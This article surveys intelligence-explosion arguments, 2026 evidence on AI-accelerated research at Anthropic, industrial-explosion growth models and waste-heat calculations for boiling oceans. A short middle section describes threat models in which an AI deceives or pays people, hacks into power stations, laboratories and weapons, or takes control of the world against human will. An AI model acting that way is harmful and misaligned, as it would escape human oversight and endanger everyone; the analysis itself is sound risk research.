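# Physical catastrophe from an intelligence explosion: boiling oceans, lost atmosphere and other planetary scenarios

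## What an intelligence explosion is and how it could reach the physical world

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Some writers argue that it could end in planet-wide physical destruction, such as boiling oceans, unbreathable air, or self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere. In most of these accounts, the destruction comes from a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. For the argument to hold, improvements in AI must speed up further AI research enough to produce such a system, and the system must then move enough matter and energy to damage a planet.

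The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

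The argument does not establish how quickly machines would improve. A machine that can design its successor may still need a long time to do it, and each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

### The feedback loop and the returns to research

Current versions of the argument start with AI far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. AI research consists of writing code, planning experiments, running them on large computers and deciding what to try next, and AI systems can take over parts of this work before they can do all of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which a company gives its AI a large share of its coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner, does even more of the work and speeds up the development of the model after it. The end point is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds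 itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research, meaning how much improvement a given amount of research produces. Suppose that each new generation of AI doubles the speed at which a laboratory does research, and that the first generation takes 12 months to develop. If the next generation needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes only 9 months. If it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months despite the faster research.

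| Research needed, relative to the generation before | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, the intervals shrink so fast that any number of generations would fit into 48 months. This is not a forecast, because a limit such as chips, electricity or the method itself would interrupt the pattern first. Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, and the outcome depends on whether that difficulty grows faster than the researchers' speed.

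A second complication is that speeding up one part of the work does not speed up the whole by the same factor. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered the case of Anthropic researchers who produce eight times as much code as before. If they used to spend half their time coding, then under a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even if each researcher's output rises 2.8-fold, AI progress may not speed up as much, because experiments also need computing power, which does not increase when researchers work faster.

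### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The most detailed evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

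The estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of a public index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR's chart, which appears in the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), shows the score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR got factors from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, also reports a factor of 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

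Faster progress in AI does not show what caused the speedup. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated relative to a straight-line trend from 2023 onward, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A design change can therefore speed up progress without a feedback loop. METR looked for such causes behind the acceleration at Anthropic. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but thought that causes other than AI had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. For October 2026, it guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research.

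Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to strike confidential material from the public version, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision. He said the details are commercially sensitive and could give competitors a roadmap, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

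The remaining public evidence points to AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimates a speedup of about 2 times for the company as a whole. People may overrate their own gains, and even a real twelvefold gain would speed up research overall by less, because AI does not speed up every part of it. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two more of METR's caveats. The acceleration may hold only for tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look larger than it is.

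METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of a serious one within the next 12 months, though its view of individual obstacles changed several times as more information came in. Anthropic has promised stricter security and monitoring once its AI compresses two years of progress into one, and it said in an August risk report that it had not reached that point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version of that report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

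Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that no intelligence explosion was imminent. His case, as the economist Noah Smith summarises it on his blog Noahpinion, is that figures from OpenAI show AI automating only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, that further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress had not visibly sped up. If METR's report is right, progress has since visibly sped up, but the report does not address the first point. Naam has since argued that point more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's systems finish with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the best-known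 forecasts imply.

Naam uses little Anthropic data, because the company has not released figures of that kind, and METR's assessment covers Anthropic alone. Both findings could be true, since models may be improving twice as fast on tasks with a clear right answer while struggling with work that nobody has clearly specified. If so, the disagreement is about which kind of task AI research is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, thinks it resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years because a machine can check the answers and practise thousands of times. By his figures, an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. Naam's data are a reason to doubt that AI research resembles mathematics that closely, at least so far.

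Luis Garicano and Alex Imas approach the question through economics. By Smith's account, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find diminishing returns to research spending, with each unit of progress costing more than the last. They also estimate a model of self-improving research and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The cost of further progress is the right quantity to measure, but past spending is an imperfect guide to it because human researchers did nearly all the work, and a cheap and plentiful substitute for them would change that cost.

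Forecasts moved sharply after METR's report. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts when what it calls a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best humans without AI. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest date, gave even odds of arrival before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. The next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), shows that by 10 November all its authors put the arrival in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist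 before 2028.

The group starts from METR's two numbers. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher could arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress linearly gives a date by the end of 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's own model, restricted to runs that agree with METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

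The agreement adds less support than it seems to, because the authors name METR's report as the largest single influence on their change of mind. Their forecasts therefore rely mostly on its evidence, including the part that no outsider can inspect. They say they published in haste, and they could not determine why their earlier model failed to predict the acceleration. In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz, who expects AI to advance very fast in 2027, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%.

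### From software to the physical world

By itself, even a superhuman AI researcher would change only the state of computer chips and what appears on screens. It would need energy, machinery and materials, or people to act for it, before it could alter an ocean or an atmosphere.

The most readily available way for an AI system to act on the physical world is through people, whom it could pay, persuade or deceive. Many would carry out its designs simply because the designs work and the customer pays. A system that can break into networks could also take over equipment already under computer control, such as power stations, chemical plants, automated laboratories and weapons. The largest effects would need new equipment. If robots could build robots and the factories that make them, human labour would no longer limit production, and physical production could grow rapidly in what is called an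 industrial explosion.

These means work at different speeds. A laboratory can copy a finished AI model in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build. An AI's capabilities could therefore grow much faster than its physical power. People would have time to notice and respond in a scenario that depends on vast industry, but much less time in one that needs only a single laboratory and something that multiplies on its own.

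Smith has a different objection to emphasizing the explosion. He argues on Noahpinion that at the present steady rate of progress, AI will surpass humans in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway, and that robotics also looks within reach of current methods. If so, most planetary scenarios do not strictly require an intelligence explosion. A sudden rise would still leave less time to test a system, pass a law or switch something off.

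### Three routes and three outcomes

Writers who predict planetary damage have different causes in mind. One is a side-effect catastrophe, in which machines pursuing some other goal build so many mines, power plants and computing centres that the heat or pollution damages the planet, much as burning coal has warmed the climate. This would require an enormous industry and a reason why nobody halts it. One possible reason is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the will of humans. Another is rivalry between states that each refuse to stop first.

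In a deliberate attack, an AI system or a person who commands one intends the destruction, perhaps to remove humans as an obstacle or to make a threat credible. An attacker can choose the easiest weapon that works, which makes the more spectacular methods less likely. Anyone able to boil an ocean could almost certainly kill people with far less effort.

An accident can happen without a hostile AI or a loss of control. A human or an AI builds a device or runs an experiment that behaves in a way its makers did not foresee. The main question is whether the failure is physically possible, and researchers can sometimes answer it using physics or biology, without a theory of what AI systems want.

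The word "catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes. A badly damaged world may have lost billions of people and much of its farmland, but still have survivors who rebuild. Human extinction can leave most other life intact, as a disease that infected only humans would. Ending all life is much harder, because microbes live kilometres down in the rock, some microbes grow at temperatures above 120 °C, and life recovered from the asteroid impact that killed about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago. Each outcome needs its own argument, but public debate often conflates them. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI systems have some capability from the time until they affect the physical world, until humans can no longer change course, and until everyone is dead. On thezvi, he includes a remark by an OpenAI employee known as roon that some people say "loss of control" when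 they mean total extinction and others when they mean something much milder.

The main scenarios differ in cause and outcome. Nearly all the energy that machines and people use ends up as waste heat, which could boil the oceans if industry grew large enough. Industry on that scale might also use up the oxygen in the air or upset the chemistry of the sea. An attacker could deliberately heat the climate with powerful greenhouse gases, a possibility that the American research institute RAND has studied. Engineered organisms or self-replicating machines the size of molecules could spread until they had consumed the biosphere. A weapon or a high-energy physics experiment could set off a reaction that ignites the atmosphere or destroys the planet. A superintelligence could also collect the Sun's energy by surrounding it with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of orbiting collectors, which would leave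 the Earth in the dark.

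## How fast automated industry could grow

Boiling the oceans with waste heat or surrounding the Sun with collectors would take an industry far larger than today's. World output now doubles every few decades, and at that rate industry would take about three centuries to grow a thousandfold. Writers who expect such outcomes sooner base their forecasts on an industrial explosion.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* starts from constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much. A country today can turn its output into more tools and factories but not into more workers, so extra factories would soon be short of staff. If robots could do every job, including building robots, companies could use their output to add workers too, and each round of investment would make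 a larger one possible. Epoch AI put a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 into a standard growth model and got growth of 30% a year, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years.

### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the process into three stages and estimates the speed of each. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

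They expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, partly because robots take far longer to build than AI models take to copy, and because robots improve more slowly. They estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so every year or less.

In the opening stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise them continuously, while other AI systems replanned the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the increase in output by multiplying three gains. Bringing average workers close to the best would roughly double output, since studies within firms find the best workers 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the mean. Better organisation would triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as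 the average firm. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double it again. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

A tenfold gain seems too high an estimate. Top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so the first two gains overlap. Manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide, so doubling their number would be hard. Extra labour is also not enough on its own, since a steelworks, for example, needs furnaces and ore too. Whatever its size, this gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can physically work.

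The next stage is the fully automated factory. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole would reproduce, although no single robot would copy itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could double in about one year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour.

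One way to estimate the growth rate is to compare what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints "billion" for both). If all that value went into new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. This leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost, but the authors think that running factories day and night would more than make up for them. Better management by AI could then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

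The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the factories already exist, and doubling the robot population every five months would require building new ones within weeks. Allowing for factory construction lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human planning and design shorten it to about a year. The paper presents this method as the less reliable of the two, and one line of its appendix gives the initial doubling time as "a few years", so the one-year figure is less certain than it appears.

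In the last stage, nanotechnology, molecule-sized machines do the building. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface per gram through which to absorb material. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could go on to build a modern economy. They instead set the limit at a doubling time of days or weeks, based on animals with brains. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

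Industry could grow faster or slower than this analogy suggests. Flies did not evolve to reproduce as fast as physics allows, so an engineered machine might copy itself faster. But an industry has to start from ore, air and energy, whereas flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made. Scientists also disagree about whether general-purpose molecular machines are possible.

Industry would need a lot of technical progress to go from doubling every year to doubling every few days. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how growth would speed up using learning curves, which track how far costs fall as an industry produces more. From data on chemicals, energy, electronics and other industries, they judge that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became half as expensive and so multiplied twice as fast. With a middle value of three, if the first three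 doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The total stays below six years however many doublings follow. Real growth would hit a limit at some point, but the curves don't show where. Davidson and Hadshar add that a single kind of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back everything else.

### Binder's calculation from industrial data

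In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) replaced these rough figures with a calculation from American government data. Binder is a physicist who works at Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence or other new technology. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that machinery has been strong and precise enough for decades. If he is right, an industrial explosion does not need an intelligence explosion first.

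He works from the input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of American steel requirements for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest full American tables cover 2017 and distinguish 402 industries. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

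The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. His method can be illustrated with an invented economy that has two industries and no human workers. Making 100 machines a year takes 50 machines and 100 units of electricity, and generating that electricity takes another 75 machines. A stock of 125 machines therefore produces 100 new ones a year. If a tenth of the stock wears out annually, 12.5 of the new machines replace old ones and 87.5 add to the stock, which grows at a rate of 87.5/125, or 0.70 a year. New machines start work as soon as they are ready, so the growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by 0.70, or almost exactly one year.

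Growing at that rate requires the right balance between the two industries. Suppose 20 of the same 125 machines start in machine building and 105 in power stations, because most of the electricity used to go to households. The machine builders can make only 40 machines a year, or 27.5 after replacements, so the stock grows at 0.22 a year. If the new machines all go into machine building, growth speeds up until the ratio of machine building to power stations reaches 50 to 75. At that ratio neither industry has idle equipment, and the growth rate is von Neumann's maximum.

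For hundreds of industries the same reasoning becomes a matrix equation, (I − A − D)v = gKv, where v lists the output of each industry and I is the identity matrix. Per unit of output, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D the equipment that wears out and K the equipment it needs. The left side is the output that remains after replacing the goods used up and the equipment worn out, and the right side is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The solution gives the maximum g and the mix of industries that achieves it. In the American data, construction and machinery make up a large share of this mix. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts machinery at 17% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with about 1% now.

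The series adds real-world costs one at a time. The doubling times below, in years, follow from its growth rates.

| Costs included so far | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with realistic stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment only, labour free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
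| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Part of output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The cost of robots matters less to the result than one might expect. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. In Binder's own figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips stretches the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do now, although his essay claims that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Even then, growth would be far faster than in today's economy, which consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

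Tables for other rich countries give similar rates, so the result is not peculiar to American industry. But it should not count as independent confirmation of Davidson and Hadshar, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory value, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

### The slow start, and how fast it could become

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to the ideal mix of industries from today's economy, which has too much capacity serving consumers and too little making machinery. Binder looks for the quickest path that keeps living standards at their present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity is the slowest of the industries that growth depends on, because it is already large and each new power station takes a lot of equipment. Its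 first doubling takes 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and new equipment works immediately, and about four to five years with plausible building delays and saving rates.

If owners reinvest half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into service, electricity doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. In the quicker version, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. These times start when AI can run everything, and they don't account for any hesitation by investors.

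Later growth might be faster than one doubling a year even without new inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers which existing methods would suit an economy with almost free labour, and they are often old ones. A 1947 steelworks employed more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel, so it would reproduce faster if robots replaced the workers. Cheap equipment that wears out quickly would also be better than durable equipment, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of its life. Binder's central range for growth with these methods is a doubling every four to eight months. He says several of the inputs are uncertain, including how flimsy equipment can become before it fails.

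Finally, he looks to energy for a physical limit on growth. Every power source takes energy to build, and its energy payback time is how long it must run to return that energy. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and delivered 10 a day would have a payback time of ten days. An economy that depends on such panels cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the payback time, even if nothing else limits growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar power with current technology has an energy payback time of about 1.6 years. That caps growth at 0.64 a year, or one doubling every 13 months.

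Much of that energy goes into making panels last for decades. Binder designs a system to last one year. Robots roll out a thin plastic film over the ground, with light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries supply power at night, and aluminium lines transmit it. With 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time to build them, the energy supply could double every ten days to a month, depending on the design.

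This is a speculative upper limit on how fast one sector could grow. Nobody makes such panels at scale, and engineers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model to help design the system and to estimate how much equipment its factories need. He says that robots and chips, which have long supply chains, may limit growth more than energy does. He leaves molecular machines out of the main calculation, but notes that if they did all their work on site and needed no power lines, energy alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

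### What could slow it down

Economists who study growth mostly expect much slower growth than this. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Better machines help little while people still do the slow parts by hand. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but has not made anyone 100 million times more productive. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

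Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that, in the economists' model, this implies output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. The economists' fastest scenario reaches growth of 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At that rate, output would double in under six years. The blogger expects growth of at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier.

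Binder replies that people whose work AI takes over can do the tasks that remain. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and he expects AI to have mastered those tasks by then. This assumes that displaced workers are able and willing to do them. It also means that growth would stop at twentyfold if AI never mastered the remaining tasks. Growing a thousandfold with the same workforce would require machines to do all but one task in a thousand. Needing humans for 5% of tasks would hardly limit an economic boom, but it would probably prevent the largest planetary scenarios.

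Part of the disagreement arises because Jones and Tonetti forecast the value of output, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made steel almost free, steel would be a tiny share of the economy's value however much of it they made, and most of the value would come from childcare and other human services. The economy's value could then grow modestly while material production and energy use rose enormously, and it is this physical growth that could damage a planet. Weak links within heavy industry, such as repairs that no robot can do, would slow both kinds of growth.

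Binder concedes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists may be right that full automation will not happen, but calls this a question about technology rather than economics. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that economists usually model AI as a tool for workers, and that explosive growth is hard to avoid in models where robots can replace workers. It also acknowledges that financial markets show no sign that investors expect faster growth. Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), was reposted on a discussion forum by someone who commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair reading, because Binder estimates how fast growth could be, not how fast it will be.

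Construction delays are easier to quantify. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that if an economy would grow at rate a without delays, and new equipment takes time T to come into service, its actual growth rate g satisfies g = a·e^(−gT). For an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 2 per year, a six-month delay cuts the rate to 1.13 and lengthens the doubling time from about four months to seven. The same delay slows growth proportionally more in an economy that would otherwise grow faster, but delays alone do not stop growth. Some delays are already short. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years.

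Production of advanced chips may be harder to expand. In the discussion under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader doubts that extra spending could quickly expand an industry so complex, with such long lead times. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that a larger chip industry could compensate for the long lead times. He also admits that he has not studied the question in detail and that his broad industrial categories could hide a bottleneck. His doubling times, like Davidson and Hadshar's, depend on cheap AI labour, an assumption that a chip shortage would undercut.

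Raw materials limit growth less at first. Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder finds that even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Oil is an exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and a switch to solar or nuclear power would move the doubling time closer to two years than one. For metals, his detailed estimates stop at ten times today's economy. By then copper miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, not far above the point where the metal is bound up in ordinary rock and takes at least a hundred times more energy to extract. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Extending his growth rates to a thousandfold expansion assumes that substitutes will be found for all other scarce materials too.

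Governments could also ban the robots or limit their numbers, but Binder thinks this would only slow the explosion. An automated economy could start almost anywhere, and a country that refused to build one would fall behind its rivals in wealth and arms. If two equal countries could each double their industry in about ten months by reinvesting everything, but one consumed half its output, the other would have twice as much industry after two years. This competitive pressure is real, but Binder does not consider what happens when growth starts to do visible damage. A country would find foreign factories harder to ignore once they were overheating the planet, and it could threaten or attack them.

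Demand may also limit growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take somewhat more than ten times today's physical output. New luxuries would add to that, but consumers are unlikely to want a thousand times as much steel. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* replies that arms races and projects to remake the world for an ideology or religion have no natural upper limit. AI systems that had taken over might also have goals that required more industry. Growth far beyond human needs therefore depends on a motive of this kind, and production data can't show whether one would exist.

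### How long large growth would take

The table gives the years needed to reach various multiples of today's output at a steady doubling time. Each tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings.

| Doubling time | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| One year | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 | 13 |
| Two years | 6.6 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 30 years | 100 | 199 | 299 | 399 |

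The one-month row depends on technology that does not exist. Binder's slow start would add roughly four or five years to the one-year row, so a thousandfold increase would take about 15 years from full automation. Even with a doubling time of two years, the same increase would happen within a single working life.

Energy limits the growth shown in the right-hand columns. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. That is about 330 times present use, a level that an economy doubling every year would reach in eight or nine years. Unless industry became more efficient, 10,000 times today's output would need 180,000 terawatts, about as much as all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Industry on that scale would have to rely on nuclear fusion or on collectors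 in space, and most of the energy it used on Earth would end up as heat.

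## Waste heat and the boiling of the oceans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the idea of boiling oceans to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Part of the book is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. According to a review in The Spectator, tiny fusion generators in the story copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet heats to temperatures that only machines can withstand.

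Yudkowsky and Soares list "Boiling the oceans as coolant" among chapter 9's speculative technologies in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible and concede that the exact technologies are hard to predict. They give no heat calculation there, and refer readers to a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas on self-replicating machines that consume ecosystems.

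According to the news report *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky pointed to the limit on how fast the Earth can radiate heat when he spoke on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*. If fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, he said, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". The catastrophe would be a side effect of that expansion.

The sea in particular might boil because industry would use it as a coolant. Many power stations already pump seawater through their condensers to carry heat away. Evaporating water takes several times as much heat as warming it to boiling point, so an industry that boiled the sea away could, for a while, produce much more heat than the planet can radiate.

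### The energy balance

The concern about waste heat is older than the debate about AI. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that, if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat it produced would rival the heat from the Sun in less than 200 years. Growth has slowed since. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) turn this reasoning into a simple formula to estimate how long any technological species could keep increasing its energy use on its home planet.

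The formula relies on the energy balance. At a steady temperature, a planet radiates as much heat as it gains, and a warmer surface radiates more. If machines add heat, the surface warms until the extra radiation matches the extra heat:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,360 watts per square metre. A is the share reflected back to space, about 0.3. S is divided by four because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts the sunlight. The Earth therefore absorbs an average of 238 watts per square metre. Q is the waste heat, T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which stops some of the surface's radiation from escaping.

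Today's average surface temperature is about 288 K, or 15 °C. If the greenhouse effect stays the same, the formula becomes

T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^¼

Balbi and Lingam put world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours. That is an average of about 20 terawatts, slightly more than the 18 terawatts in other estimates. Spread over the Earth's surface, it comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much, so waste heat contributes negligibly to present global warming.

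Waste-heat calculations treat all energy use as heat, which is almost exactly right. A car's motion ends up warming the air and the brakes, and a computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Murphy, the physicist who writes the blog Do the Math, names two exceptions, light sent into space and the energy stored by lifting materials to construct buildings, and considers the second very minor.

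The temperatures below are arithmetic from the formula.

| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (W/m²) | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.04 | 15 °C |
| 100 times | 4 | 16 °C |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 26 °C |
| 4,300 times | 172 | 57 °C |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 95 °C |

A hundredfold increase in today's energy use would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C, less than greenhouse gases already have. A thousandfold increase would warm it by about 11 °C, and the balance temperature would reach 100 °C at an increase of roughly 10,800 times.

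These temperatures are probably too low. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a climate simulation of the extra heat that the continental United States and western Europe might give off in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice, which exposes darker ground, and extra water vapour, which traps more heat. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling carbon dioxide adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about 3 °C, which is more than twice the warming per watt that the formula gives. That ratio can't be relied on up to 40 watts per square metre, but if it held, a thousandfold increase in waste heat would warm the planet by about 30 °C.

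### How hot is too hot

The Earth would become very hard to live on well before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling by Strona and Bradshaw in which rapid warming of about 6 °C is enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, because species that depend on one another die out together. By the formula, that takes about 500 times today's energy use. They also cite an estimate by Sherwood and Huber that about 12 °C of warming would make large parts of the planet uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. When the air is hot and humid enough, sweating no longer cools the body. Warming of 12 °C takes about 1,050 times today's energy use.

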